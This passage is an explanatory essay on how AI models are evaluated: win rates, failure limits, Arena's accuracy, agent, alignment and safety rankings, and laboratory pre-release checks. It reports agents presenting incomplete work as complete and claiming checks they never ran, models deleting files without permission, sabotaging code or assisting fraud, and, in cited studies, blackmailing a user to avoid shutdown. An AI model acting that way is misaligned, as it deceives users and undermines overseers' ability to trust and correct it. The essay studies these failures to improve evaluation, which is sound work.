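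Even a plain success rate can be treated as a win rate. If the judge prefers any success to any failure and calls equal results a tie, as with right-or-wrong rewards, ranking models by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by how many tasks they complete. For example, a model that completes 70% of tasks has a 55% win rate against one that completes 60%, counting each tie as half a win.

This reply saves the formula but makes it less informative. Once the choice of judges determines whether the truthful model wins, most of the disagreement is about which judges to choose, and "maximise win rate" doesn't help with that. Careful judging is also expensive, and some answers are too long or too technical for anyone to check in full.

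Better judges don't help much with rare disasters either. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000 and loses every comparison on those tasks, its win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to detect with any realistic number of comparisons. A separate limit on sabotage would stop a high win rate from making up for it, much as a medical trial reports side effects alongside its main outcome.

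Unlike a weighted sum, a limit doesn't let a good score on one metric make up for a bad score on another. Suppose one model has a win rate of 58% and gives sycophantic answers to 12% of test prompts, while another has 52% and 3%. Subtracting half the sycophancy rate from the win rate puts the first model ahead, 52 to 50.5. Subtracting the whole rate puts the second ahead, 49 to 46. With a sycophancy limit of 5%, the first model is rejected whatever its win rate. The developer still has to choose the limit, but can do so before seeing the results and can explain it to people who have no view on how to weigh sycophancy against win rate.

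Checking that a model stays within a limit on failures takes many tests. If it passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. Extra checks, like extra comparisons between models, also produce more false alarms, and the developer then has to decide which failures to take seriously as a launch date approaches. In April 2025, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence and trusted the reassuring kind, so adding metrics helps little unless the developer has also decided which of them can stop a release.

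There is less reason to use a single signal for training. In 2026, Arena trained image generators with a mixture of two rewards, one derived from 5 million votes and one from explicit rubrics. The open model FLUX.2-dev rose to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard as a result. This shows that a model can do well on votes without being trained on votes alone, though it doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed.

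### What Arena measures besides votes

Arena built its reputation on votes, and in 2026 it added several measures that don't depend on them. In July, it launched an optional ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. A program extracts claims from the two answers in a comparison, search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average does better. An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are false. Arena then fits one Bradley–Terry model to the votes and the factual results, with a default weight of 25% on the factual results.

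For two models, ignoring a small correction, the fitted win probability is the weighted average of a model's vote share and its average factual accuracy score. A model that wins 55% of votes but averages only 0.40 on accuracy gets 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 0.51 and narrowly leads. If accuracy had a weight of one third, the models would tie. Arena expects the default weight to keep unfactual models from topping the leaderboard, but a weighted average can't guarantee this. A model that averaged 0.20 on accuracy would still lead if it won more than 60% of the votes.

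Arena's results support measuring accuracy separately. Across more than 2 million claims, models' factual scores had only a weak positive correlation with their scores from votes. Claude and Gemini models tended to fall or stay level as the weight on facts increased, while GPT and Grok models tended to rise or stay level. About 87% of claims in ordinary text comparisons were true. However, the search agents that check these claims can make mistakes, and they skip claims they can't settle by searching the web.

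For agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, Arena gave up pairwise votes altogether. The leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026 averaged five signals:

| Signal | What Arena counted | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final approval or disapproval of a task | User |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | User |
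| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's response to a correction | User |
| Command recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after causing an error | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

Arena assigns the main model at random in each session, then compares each model's average outcome with the average across all models. If three models have approval rates of 70%, 60% and 50%, their scores on that signal are +10, 0 and −10 points. Randomisation matters because people would otherwise give their hardest jobs to the models they trust most.

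Three of the five signals still depend on users' reactions, so an agent that pleased people without finishing the work could do well on them. Arena noticed this danger in its own data, where some agents presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who didn't notice would presumably click "approve". Arena replaced this first version with the Agent Arena Index in November 2026 and revised the signals.

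The Arena Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, measures such behaviour directly by comparing how well 27 models followed people's intentions in 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But some frontier models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. A user would probably notice the missing files, but could easily believe the false claims and give the model a good vote.

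On 3 December 2026, Arena added a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the test. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, such as for help with scams or cyberattacks, from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each model five times on each request in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had really helped.

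The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts with 68.3% of the requests. If it had the same 44.2% chance of complying on every run, whatever the request, that figure would have been about 95%, so it must refuse some requests much more reliably than others. Agents complied in 26.9% of the runs they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% of those they began with text. A single compliance rate would not show either pattern. Arena calls the ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

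Arena itself wrote in August 2026 that a "single, performance-only agentic leaderboard is no longer sufficient", because users also need to know which model suits their kind of task and what the task will cost. That is a good argument about choosing a product, but it has less force for a researcher comparing two training methods on the same data, who needs a common score to tell which is better.

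There is also a commercial reason not to rely too heavily on any one evaluator. Arena sells detailed evaluations to the companies it ranks, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. That doesn't show that the rankings are biased, but any bias would be easier to notice if the field had several independent evaluators.

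### What laboratories check before a release

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode gives an unusually full list of what a laboratory checks besides users' preferences. Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and had experts talk to the model. Its safety tests could block a release but dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, in effect setting limits on these problems instead of weighing them against popularity.

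Researchers also put models in high-stakes situations to look for misconduct that a random sample of prompts would almost certainly miss. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. In earlier experiments of this kind, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Developers can't use these tests to estimate how often a model will misbehave in use, because the researchers chose the situations.

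Some public scoreboards measure risk separately from ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a dashboard with separate rankings for text, vision and risks. The risk ranking averages six tests of dangerous behaviour, so it has the same problem as a single metric, on a smaller scale. A model that misbehaves in 2% of cases on five tests and 80% on the sixth averages 15%, the same as a model that misbehaves in 15% on every test. A developer who wants to rule out the first model has to set a limit for each test.
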